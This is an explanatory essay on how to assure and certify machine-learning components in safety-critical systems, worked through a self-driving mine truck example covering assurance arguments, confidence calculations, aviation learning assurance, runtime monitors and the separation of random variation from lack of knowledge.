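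The truck's case is not deductive, because all five subclaims could hold while the truck brakes on cue but takes 52 m to stop. Nothing in the table covers stopping distance, and the margin in the ten trials was too small to cover 999 stops in 1,000, even in clear weather. This gap is a defeater that the company has to answer. It could lower the speed limit and add a subclaim about stopping distance, with new trials as evidence.

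Some defeaters weaken the link between evidence and claim. For example, if the scorers learned their job on an earlier version of the truck with different braking rules, their good record is weak evidence for subclaim 2. Other defeaters are evidence that a claim is false, such as a near miss recorded in a site supervisor's logbook but missing from the test log.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they recommend, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false:

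weight = [P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)] ÷ [P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false)]

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. The 1,000 clean demands have a weight of (0.90 − 0.37) ÷ (0.90 + 0.37), or 0.42, as evidence that the truck fails once in 10,000 demands rather than once in 1,000. With 2,995 clean demands, the weight would be 0.87. If the staged demands were so easy that either kind of truck would pass them all, the weight would be zero however many the company ran. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high to calculated values, since the benefit comes from having to ask the question.

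An argument meets their standard, indefeasibility, when its writers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Some doubt can remain if people have examined it and consciously accepted it. The assessor might accept small differences between trucks on this basis.

Nobody can verify the second half of that standard directly. If the company and its reviewers had never thought of fog, they would have found no unresolved doubt about it, and the argument would have looked complete. An assessor can check only how hard people searched for doubts and whether they knew enough about mines and neural networks to find them.

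### Putting a number on the argument

A certifier may still want to know how confident to be in the whole argument. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure of each of the truck's five subclaims. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five subclaims hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the doubts might be related, the assessor can add the five 5% doubts to find that the probability of any subclaim being false is at most 25%, so the probability that all five hold is at least 75%.

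Both results are well below 95%, although every subclaim reached 95%. To be 95% sure of all five together, the assessor would need to be about 99% sure of each. Real cases contain many more claims, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that multiplying the confidence in 15 to 25 high-confidence claims might give only medium confidence overall.

The doubt about the failure rate adds to this. The cautious Bayesian calculation gave 95.7% confidence that the truck meets its target, but only if the tests were sound. Multiplying that by 77% gives 74%. This figure is cautious because it counts the truck as unsafe whenever a subclaim is false, even though a problem such as a gap in the test log weakens the evidence without making the truck less safe.

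Other methods keep ignorance separate from doubt. Evidence theory does so with its lower and upper degrees of support. Subjective logic, which draws on evidence theory and probability theory, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An analyst with r successes and s failures usually calculates them like this:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

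uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The analyst also chooses a base rate, a default probability that stands in for missing evidence, and calculates the expected success rate as belief plus base rate times uncertainty. After the truck's 1,000 clean demands, uncertainty is only 0.002. With a base rate of one half, the expected failure rate is 1 in 1,002. This average meets the target, but the calculation is equivalent to updating the uniform prior, which gives only 63% confidence that the truck's actual failure rate does. Low uncertainty is therefore not enough to pass the truck.

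In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods for scoring confidence in an assurance argument. Five used Bayesian networks, five used evidence theory or something similar, and two used other techniques. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' own worked examples, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that all 12 methods could produce implausible answers.

For example, if an analyst averaged the scores of the truck's five subclaims, four at 95% and the one about fog at zero, the argument would score 76%, even though the top claim depends on all five.

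Bloomfield and Rushby accept the criticism and narrow the role of the numbers. They say assessors should first check, without any arithmetic, that each step is deductive and each defeater has an answer, and only then multiply confidences or add doubts. They would limit Bayesian networks to individual steps. Assessors following this procedure would stop at the empty fog row in the truck's case and not score it.

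That deals with the averaging problem, but it doesn't show where the 95% for each subclaim comes from. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) make the same complaint about quantitative methods in general, which need reliable confidence values as inputs even though those values are matters of judgement.

The scores are more useful for finding the weak point. Suppose the company installs a fog detector that the assessor trusts only 50%, so that the five subclaims have a combined score of 41%. Raising the other four from 95% to 99% would bring the combined score to 48%, while raising only the detector to 95% would bring it to 77%. The company should therefore spend its money on the detector, even if all these percentages are somewhat wrong.

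### Updating the argument from field data

Another response to the criticism is to calculate only where there are successes and failures to count. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) does this for one learned component at a time and leaves the rest of the safety case to other kinds of reasoning. It divides the operational domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate subjective-logic opinion for each. The data can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in the real vehicle without controlling it.

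A vehicle often cannot identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates an 80% chance of fog and a 20% chance of clear air, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in clear air. To get an overall opinion, the method weights each situation by how often it occurs.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations whose failure rates they had set. The estimates settled around the true rates and stayed less certain for the rarer situations. The simulation followed the method's own assumptions, so it checked only the arithmetic.

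They then trained an object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and examined how many of the people in its validation images it found:

| Conditions | People found | Expected rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58% | 0.005 |
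| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure alone does not show that the detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate opinions, the expected rate was still 65%, but the uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate. An engineer could use the table to decide to keep the vehicle out of fog or to run the next tests there.

In fog, the result also depends on the base rate. Raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the expected rate from 22% to 28%, but hardly changed the clear-day rate. The data contained only one goods vehicle on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method put the expected success rate for that case at 33%, all of which came from the base rate.

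Mislabelled weather is more worrying, because the counts from Herd and colleagues suggest that it can create false precision. If the vehicle mistook 1% of its clear-day results for foggy ones, about 42 results would join the original 22 in the foggy group. The expected rate in fog would double to 51%, and the stated uncertainty would fall by almost two thirds. Herd and colleagues imitated such mistakes by moving clear-day results into the foggy group, but they concluded that the mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations without creating false precision.

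The number of situations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, so the truck's 1,000 demands would average about one per situation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that the method never discounts old data, treats missing a nearby person the same as missing a distant one behind an obstacle, and cannot allow for situations that nobody has listed. They have not yet tried it on several components together. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same calculus to the safety argument itself while the system is running.

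### Where arguments about machine learning are weakest

Burton and Herd looked for the weakest points in a typical safety argument for a learned component. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Analysts can express the first as a number, such as the spread of results or the width of a confidence interval. The two deeper kinds arise when the evidence is incomplete or irrelevant, and when people understand the situation too poorly for numbers to mean much. Test statistics reduce the first kind, but the gaps in arguments about machine learning tend to come from the other two.

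Burton and Herd's example is a network that recognises pedestrians. The first weakness is that nobody can fully define a pedestrian, so nobody can show that the requirements or the training data cover every kind. They suggest making the task easier by requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not, and by restricting where it operates.

The argument can also be weak where it infers safety from measured properties. For instance, developers can measure how well a network performs under sensor noise, but they may not know whether noise causes the failures that hurt people. Burton and Herd recommend analysing the causes of actual errors and revising the requirements to match, repeatedly if necessary.

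They also doubt arguments that rely on a detector for unfamiliar inputs. To build one, developers must first define what is familiar, which raises the same problem as defining a pedestrian. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so there are few on which to test the detector. The truck's fifth subclaim depends on a similar detector, but for fog, which the company can at least name and go out and find.

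Burton and Herd believe that a convincing argument may be possible when the surroundings are hard to predict but engineers understand the system, or when the system is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. When the surroundings, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with current methods. The truck has an opaque network, but it works on a private site where the company controls who enters. Restricting it to fixed routes in clear weather and requiring it to stop for any obstacle would bring it closer to the cases where a convincing argument may be possible. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) extend this analysis in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 safety symposium. They identify additions to conventional assurance that together "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

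The gaps are wider for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, for which developers and regulators are now considering safety cases too. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and that a supplier may change the model without telling the companies that use it. A general-purpose model also has no fixed setting, so Bloomfield and Rushby would leave much of the hazard analysis to whoever builds it into a product. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, observe that the top claim is often a flat statement that deployment poses no unacceptable risk, which the evidence can rarely establish outright, so confidence in the claim needs its own assessment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable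 Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes requiring the people who decide on deployment to show that they understand the decision, how they have framed it, the system in its setting and the safety argument. They would do this by explaining these things, reasoning and predicting from them, challenging them and revising them. The proposal is partly a response to AI-written documents that look coherent although no human understands them. The paper applies the proposal to a fictional robotics company and sets out tests of understanding, but nobody has taken the tests yet.

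### When the authors want the answer to be yes

The people who write an assurance case usually work for the company that wants the certificate. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised the use of safety cases in certification in 2011. Bloomfield and Rushby cite her on the danger of confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. A team whose job is to argue that the truck is safe will look for reasons why its 1,000 demands were representative, and will probably find some. A neat tree of claims can also make a case with little evidence look thorough, and the plain statistical rule has the advantage here.

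Supporters of assurance cases reply that independent people should attack the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence, but note that they tend to be involved only occasionally and mostly near the end, when changes are expensive. They want the people writing the argument to record defeaters from the start. They also suggest asking a different team to build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier job, since one strong defeater is enough. For the truck, it could begin with the stopping distances, the missing fog tests and the date on which the engineers settled on 90%.

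It is unclear how independent the second team should be. Complete outsiders may build an argument so different from the original that their doubts don't apply to it, while people who start from the company's own tree may inherit its blind spots. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby listed countercases among the ideas that still needed evaluation, and reported "some success" in training engineers and managers and in research projects. The reply is reasonable but still mostly a proposal, and how well accepted cases have held up in service is a separate question.

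An assessor can at least check whether the challenge changed anything. If the company recorded forty doubts and answered every one by explaining why the truck was already fine, with no new test, lower speed limit or narrower approval, the challengers probably had too little time, access or independence.

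## Certify the development process and limit what the AI may do

Even after a company has answered every objection to its safety argument, nobody can predict which inputs will make the truck's network fail. Some engineers therefore stop trying to prove that the network is reliable. They control how developers build it, as aviation does with ordinary software, and design the rest of the machine so that a wrong answer from the network seldom causes an accident. The assessor then needs to know less about the AI itself.

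Limits on what the AI does may be necessary because, according to Adelard's study for the UK's nuclear regulator, it is infeasible at present for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software. In many cases, Adelard also doubts that any amount of testing could give comparable confidence. A company can still justify using AI if the system stays safe whatever the AI does, or if other components or people catch its errors in time. It can also argue that the AI removes larger risks than it adds.

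### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation's software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains. Engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, but they give software a development assurance level. Software whose failure would have worse effects gets a higher level, and its developers must work more rigorously.

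Developers of a trained network cannot trace each requirement to a line of code, so regulators want them to control the data and the training instead, which is called learning assurance. It starts with the operational domain, where developers must describe the conditions the system will meet and how often each occurs, because the network's failure rate depends on both. For the truck, they must list conditions such as fog, dust and low sun, and give the share of working time that each takes up.

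Developers then collect and label data from that domain. They use one set to train the network, another to check its progress, and a third for the final tests. If fog is rare in the mine, a faithful sample will contain little of it for training, and the network will probably do worse in fog. Adelard notes that the test data may need a higher proportion of the cases that matter than the training data has.

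During training, developers record the data, the network's design and the settings so that another team could reproduce the result. They usually revise the network many times, and each revision risks fitting it to the tests. Once the network is finished, they test it on the reserved data, then again on the vehicle's own computer, because converting a network to run on different hardware can change its outputs. Certification also covers abnormal conditions such as failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensors, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes.

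A network that keeps learning in service does not fit this scheme. Its developers would have to show that every change it could make to its own behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases.

### Rules that are still drafts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed its guidance in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works alongside them (Level 2). In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 3, which adds advanced automation (Level 3) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

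Formal rules are less advanced. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. In September it had still not published its responses to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it would not cover an aircraft system that, like the truck's, brakes without a person involved. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

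The industry's own standard is also late. EUROCAE, which writes aviation standards in Europe, and the US-based SAE International have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main document is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, once gave a publication target of the end of 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then gave June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, due on 31 December. Supporting material on use cases and reinforcement learning was due to follow by mid-2027.

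The EU's AI Act adds legal duties for high-risk systems, which include the safety components of many regulated products. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. Amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments entered into force in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For aircraft, the Act works mainly through aviation law. Most of the duties concern process, and the Act sets no tolerable failure probability, as Levy and Perl found.

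### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai expects aviation regulators to require learned components to meet a numerical target as well as an assurance level. Current guidance doesn't explain how to turn such a target into a requirement for a network, so he proposes a method.

One example is a system that uses a camera to detect no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing and warns the pilots when they approach one. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a failure to warn them counts as minor and may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment divided this allowance among the possible causes and gave the sign detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights. It then halved the figure to 2 in 10,000 to allow for an average of two signs on a four-hour flight.

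The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it fails when the network misses 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is the sum of these terms for every k from 7 to 12:

(number of ways to choose k images from 12) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

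The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which would lower the failure rate to about 1 in 20,000. To test it, he uses Hoeffding's inequality with a tolerance of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and a 0.1% chance of exceeding that tolerance. This requires 26,393 independent test images.

The method gives developers a documented reason for the accuracy they aim for, so they can't just pick a figure the network already reaches. With the same 12-image arrangement, the network could miss a person in about 16% of images and the truck would still meet its target of 1 in 1,000.

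That seems generous because the formula assumes that errors on successive images are independent. Under the same formula, a network that misses 1 image in 50 would miss fewer than one sign in a billion. That figure is not credible, because successive images of a sign are very similar, and a network that misses the sign in one image will often miss it in the next.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says engineers must verify the system on realistic data without that assumption. Even so, a network can meet the requirement for single images while the system fails to meet its target. Suppose 1 sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images. The system then fails at least five times as often as allowed, although the average miss rate has hardly changed. At the mine, the network could miss someone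 crouching beside a wheel in the same way.

Testing the whole detector against its limit of 2 in 10,000 would reveal the problem. But the zero-failure formula then requires about 15,000 independent approaches to signs, and 12 pictures of the same approach count as only one.

The method also assumes that the camera works, that images reach the network undamaged, and that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a no-entry sign. It deals with missed signs but not false alarms, and Pai says his requirements are too optimistic until someone adds these. He calls it an initial method and leaves full validation for later work.

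### Grading the evidence at Sandia

Sandia's engineers grade the evidence behind a model instead of deriving a single requirement for it. Their 2007 Predictive Capability Maturity Model is a four-level scale for grading each part of the case for a simulation separately. Assessors grade how faithfully the simulation represents the object's shape and the physics, whether the code is correct, how accurately it solves the equations, how well the results match experiments, and how well uncertainty is treated. The lowest level is enough for rough early studies, but the level for certification requires independent peer review and no significant assumptions in the uncertainty analysis.

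Acquesta adapts these elements to machine learning. The assessor would look at how well the data represent the task and whether the model is consistent with what specialists know about it. Acquesta adds explainability and wants assessors to grade how mature the explanation methods are. Validation and uncertainty analysis carry over most easily. Checking the solution is much harder to adapt, because in a simulation it means confirming that the computer solved the equations correctly, and a learned model does not start from equations.

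The truck would get uneven grades. The company has good records of braking in clear weather, but its data represent work in fog poorly, and careful analysis of the clear-weather results would not fix that.

Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, go further with a proposal for AI that senses and acts in the physical world. They would build a grid from qualities such as safety, robustness and privacy on one side and the stages of development on the other, then grade each square. They give one sample scale, for robustness:

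| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | A few informal tests |
| 2 | Documented tests that cover the known operating conditions |
| 3 | Systematic tests chosen with the help of measurements, with numerical limits on performance |
| 4 | Statistical guarantees checked across the operational domain, and monitoring in use |
| 5 | Mathematical proof that the whole system has the required properties, with verified safety responses |

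Without fog tests, the truck does not reach level 2 for all-weather work. It might reach level 2 for clear weather if its staged demands covered every condition the company knows about.

Darling and colleagues illustrate the proposal with software that detects drones in images. They generate artificial images, varying the aircraft, weather, terrain and light. They then measure the software's uncertainty, mainly by comparing the outputs of several networks. Where uncertainty is high, they generate more images like the difficult ones, retrain the networks and measure again.

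Their preliminary finding is that the software is less likely to be right when it is uncertain. They report no figures for the strength of this relationship, and they have not yet identified which features, such as light or terrain, cause the uncertainty. They also leave open how uncertain the software should be before it raises an alert, how to turn the results into a grade, and how much artificial data is enough.

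Even a strong relationship between uncertainty and error might not be enough for a certifier. Suppose the truck's AI fails on 1 demand in 100 and is visibly uncertain in 80% of those cases. If the truck stops safely whenever the AI is uncertain, the AI will still fail while confident on 2 demands in 1,000, twice the target. Retraining on the uncertain cases could also make the networks agree with each other without making them more accurate. An assessor would need the error rate on fresh real images before and after retraining, because a fall in uncertainty would not show that errors had fallen.

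### Following a process does not measure safety

A company can follow every step of a process and still build a dangerous truck. A record of careful data collection does not show how often the truck fails, and two networks at level 3 could have very different failure rates. Companies may also learn to produce the paperwork for a level without improving the system, a danger Darling and colleagues raise themselves.

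Aviation's record is the best argument for certifying the development process. The industry has certified software for decades without measuring its failure rate, and the accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby describe came from faulty requirements rather than poor verification. Most of that software would never have flown if certifiers had required a measured failure rate.

That record is weaker support for learned systems. Conventional development works partly because reviewers at each stage can find and remove faults from earlier stages, and Adelard doubts that this is possible for most trained networks. For computer-based systems, the UK's nuclear regulator expects evidence of excellent production and evidence from an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard finds both harder to supply for AI, because good production practice is still unsettled and may soon be out of date,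 and independent assessors are mostly limited to testing the system from the outside.

Aircraft also have duplicate equipment and trained pilots, and investigators study their accidents closely, so nobody can say how much of the industry's safety comes from its software process alone. Learned components have no comparable record in critical roles.

Process evidence is more useful for refusing a system than for approving one. If the truck's developers mixed their test images with their training images, or can't say which version they tested, the assessor has good reason to refuse approval. Even if they made no such mistakes, the assessor doesn't know whether the truck fails once in 100 demands or once in 10,000.

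### Watching the AI in use

This approach also limits the harm the AI can do when it is wrong. Adelard describes three kinds of runtime monitor that differ in what they check.

An environment monitor checks whether the system is still in the conditions it was designed for. On the truck, it would look for fog. Like Burton and Herd, Adelard advises against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs. It suggests limiting the system to a narrower range of conditions that simple equipment can check, or changing the surroundings, for example by adding lights. A visibility meter like those used at airports can measure fog without machine learning.

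A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the AI, such as low confidence in its answers, but it usually depends on the network it is supposed to check. Adelard also warns against treating a network's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. Darling and colleagues, by contrast, suggest requirements such as keeping uncertainty below 0.3 in specified weather. An assessor who accepted such a requirement would need separate evidence of how often the system is wrong when its uncertainty is below the threshold.

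A behaviour monitor compares the AI's decisions with fixed limits. It could prevent the truck from exceeding a set speed or leaving its route, whatever the AI decides. Tight limits are easier to justify, but they reduce the benefit of using AI. For example, a truck limited to walking pace might be safe but too slow to be useful to the mine.

### When the AI and its monitor fail together

Suppose the AI fails on 1 demand in 100, and the monitor misses 1 failure in 100. If the two are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. That is ten times better than the truck's target, so the combination appears very safe even though each component is far too unreliable on its own.

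Now suppose that 1 AI failure in 10 has a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as mud on a camera they share. The monitor still misses 1 in 100 of the other failures, so the probability that both fail is:

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109

That is about 1 in 920, and the truck just misses its target. The remedy depends on which kind of failure the company reduces:

| AI failures that also defeat the monitor | Other AI failures that the monitor misses | Both fail |
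|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 demands |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 920 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,400 |

Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other failures barely helps. Giving it its own sensor helps much more, because fewer causes then affect both the monitor and the AI.

The company would then have to show that shared failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1 in 10 AI failures, the company would need to observe 29 AI failures and the monitor would have to catch them all. If the AI fails once per 100 demands, collecting 29 failures would take about 2,900 demands, almost as many as the 2,995 needed to test the AI and monitor together against the 1 in 1,000 target. The company could replay old failures to the monitor instead, but developers have probably fixed many of those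 already, and the failures that remain in the AI may be different.

Testing the complete system is therefore often better. The results include shared failures even if no one has identified their causes, provided that the tests include the conditions that produce those failures.

### Backups that do less than the AI

A conventional system could avoid some of these shared failures because it does not learn from the same data. Adelard thinks a full conventional replacement is rarely possible, since engineers who could build one would not need the AI.

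For some tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding one. An AI could propose hundreds of designs for a component, most of them bad, while conventional software tests each design and rejects those that fail. A self-driving truck cannot brake for a person this way because it has no time to try several answers.

A backup can do a cruder job than the AI. A laser scanner connected to ordinary software could stop the truck for anything solid in its path, without deciding whether the object is a person. If the company can show that this backup fails on at most 1 demand in 100, and that its failures are independent of the AI's, the AI may fail on as many as 1 in 10. Supporting these two claims at 95% confidence each would take 299 and 29 demands without a failure, instead of 2,995 for the AI alone. The truck would make more unnecessary stops, though, because the scanner would also stop it for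 an empty crate.

Fog could still make both fail, because it hides people from the camera and scatters laser light. The backup should therefore also stop the truck whenever visibility is shorter than the stopping distance. Using radar, which fog affects much less, would also make the failures more independent.

A human supervisor is the usual alternative when no conventional backup exists, but people need time to notice a problem and react. In Pai's example, the pilots need three seconds. The truck would travel 30 m in that time at 10 metres per second. If its network recognises a person at 80 m and the truck needs 50 m to stop, waiting for a remote supervisor would use up the whole 30 m margin.

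The company can also limit what the AI does. Adelard distinguishes AI that only gives information, AI that gives advice, AI with limited control over something like a single actuator, and AI that plans complex actions for itself. It recommends working out how to assure the first three before attempting full autonomy. Listing the ways a system can go wrong is already hard when it controls one device, and probably impossible when it can plan long sequences of actions.

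The mine truck could stay within that limit if its AI only decided when to brake. Ordinary software would keep it on a fixed route and below a fixed speed, a fence would keep most people away, and visibility meters would stop work when fog arrived. A single meter at the mine entrance could miss fog further down the road, so the company would need several along the route or one on each truck.

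## Can random variation be separated from lack of knowledge?

Visibility meters can detect fog at the mine, but they don't measure how the truck behaves in it. The assessor therefore still has two kinds of uncertainty, because stops vary from one to the next and nobody knows how fog affects them. Sandia's maturity scale requires analysts to separate the two before their work can support the qualification of a high-consequence system. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews guidance from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which also stresses the distinction throughout. Handling uncertainty would take up much, and perhaps most, of the work in an analysis that follows this guidance.

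That effort is worthwhile only if someone can draw the line between the two, and if the decision depends on where the line falls.

### The case for keeping them apart

When a calculation includes only random variation, *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes the result as the proportion of systems that would meet the requirement over the long run. It adds that separating random variation from lack of knowledge lets analysts explore how much they could gain from more information. If a calculation includes both, the result may not be the failure rate of any truck that could exist.

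Engineers can also avoid the problem by leaving their lack of knowledge out of the analysis. According to *Including Epistemic Uncertainty in Engineering Decision Making*, designers most commonly count only random variation, such as how much future floods will vary. They are less likely to acknowledge that they may have chosen the wrong model or had too little data to fit it.

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, worry more about ignorance that analysts include but then average into a single probability. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a complete pack is 1 in 52. An unknown pack might have two aces of spades or none, and a single probability doesn't distinguish it from a complete pack. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* attributes to the Bayesian school the opposing view that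 one probability distribution can represent uncertainty from any source.

For a bet on one card, the Bayesians have a good case. Someone with no reason to expect any card more than another can reasonably use 1 in 52 for both packs. The difference appears when someone draws from the same pack many times.

### Why a shared unknown makes failures cluster

Suppose the assessor knows that one truck fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000. A second truck probably fails on only 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 90% sure of this, but the other 10% of belief is on a rate of 91 in 10,000. The second truck's risk on its next demand is:

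0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0091 = 0.001

So the two trucks are equally risky on one demand. The chance of getting through 1,000 demands without a failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, for the first truck. For the second it is:

0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9909¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 81%

| | Known rate of 0.001 | 90/10 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on the next demand | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average number of failures in 1,000 demands | 1 | 1 |
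| Chance of no failures in 1,000 demands | 37% | 81% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| Risk on the second demand if the first fails | 0.001 | 0.0083 |

The second truck usually has no failures in 1,000 demands, but if it is the bad kind it has about nine. Every demand depends on the same unknown, whether the truck is the bad kind, so the failures cluster.

Whether this matters depends on what the company can do about a failure. If it withdraws a truck after its first failure, it should expect 0.63 failures from the first truck over 1,000 demands and only 0.19 from the second. If it would not notice failures until the end of the year, it should expect one failure from each truck. Passing tests lowers the estimated failure rate only for the second truck. After 300 demands without a failure, the chance that it is the bad kind falls from 10% to less than 1%, while the first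 truck's rate stays at 1 in 1,000 however many tests it passes.

The effect is larger for a fleet. If the factory fits bad brakes to one truck in ten at random, the chance that a company's ten trucks all have them is 1 in 10 billion. If the 10% is instead the probability, given what is known, that a network shared by all ten trucks is bad, the chance that all ten are bad is 1 in 10. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) warned structural engineers that lack of knowledge can make random events depend on each other, and that an analyst who classifies the uncertainty wrongly may overlook the dependence.

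Earthquake engineers have encountered a similar mistake. Their basic model measures how much ground motion varies across many recording stations during a few earthquakes, and assumes it varies by the same amount at one site over many earthquakes. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption* argues that this cannot be correct where local ground conditions matter, because those conditions do not change between earthquakes. The truck's ten stopping trials could mislead in the same way. If the company ran them at ten points on the haul road, the 3 m standard deviation might come mostly from differences between those points, and a steep clay bend that produced one long stop would probably produce another.

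### The two-level calculation

Analysts usually separate random variation from lack of knowledge by nesting one loop of calculation inside another. A Sandia report by Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008), *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, covers how to present results that contain both. For the truck in fog, the procedure has three steps.

1. The outer loop picks a value for whatever nobody knows. Here that is the distance fog adds to the average stop, which the engineers put between 0 and 5 m.
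2. The inner loop holds that value fixed and simulates many stops, letting load, road surface and brake temperature vary. It records the share of stops longer than 50 m.
3. The outer loop then picks another value and repeats the simulation. The analyst keeps the results separate.

If stopping distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 m, the results are:

| Distance added by fog | Stops longer than 50 m |
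|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 m | 1 in 8,100 |
| 2 m | 1 in 2,300 |
| 3 m | 1 in 740 |
| 4 m | 1 in 260 |
| 5 m | 1 in 100 |

The truck's brakes meet the 1 in 1,000 target if fog adds no more than about 2.7 m. An analyst who treated every value from 0 to 5 m as equally likely and averaged the results would get about 1 in 500. The company would learn that the truck fails, but not that whether it passes depends on one distance the company can measure. Thirty-six stops in fog would usually be enough to estimate the average to within about 1 m.

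The method can require a lot of computation. At the lowest rate, the inner loop needs roughly a million simulated stops to produce about 30 long stops, so a hundred outer values would require about a hundred million.

*Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that separating the two kinds of uncertainty can also confuse readers about how much confidence the upper and lower bounds deserve. The truck's range of 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 100 follows entirely from the engineers' range of 0 to 5 m, so it is not a 95% confidence interval. With equal weights in the outer loop, 55% of the runs meet the target, but this does not mean the truck is safe on 55% of foggy days.

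After only ten trials, the 3 m standard deviation is uncertain too. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, note that random variation and lack of knowledge often coexist and interact, as when engineers estimate random wind loads from past records. The analyst can move the standard deviation to the outer loop and try values from 2.1 to 5.5 m. But the bell curve and the 5 m limit on the effect of fog are also assumptions. At some point the analyst has to stop moving assumptions to the outer loop and accept a judgement.

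### Fog can be either kind

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Two competent modellers can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss, the standard example of chance. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the distinction is clear only within a chosen model.

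The same is true of fog on the truck's camera. The earlier truck never fails in clear air, fails on 2% of demands in fog, and works in fog 10% of the time. A model without visibility data treats the effect of fog as random and gives the truck a failure rate of 1 in 500 demands. With data from a visibility meter, the model can give separate failure rates of zero in clear air and 1 in 50 in fog. The company can then prevent the failures by stopping work in fog. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning in general, noting that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, even though people sometimes call it irreducible.

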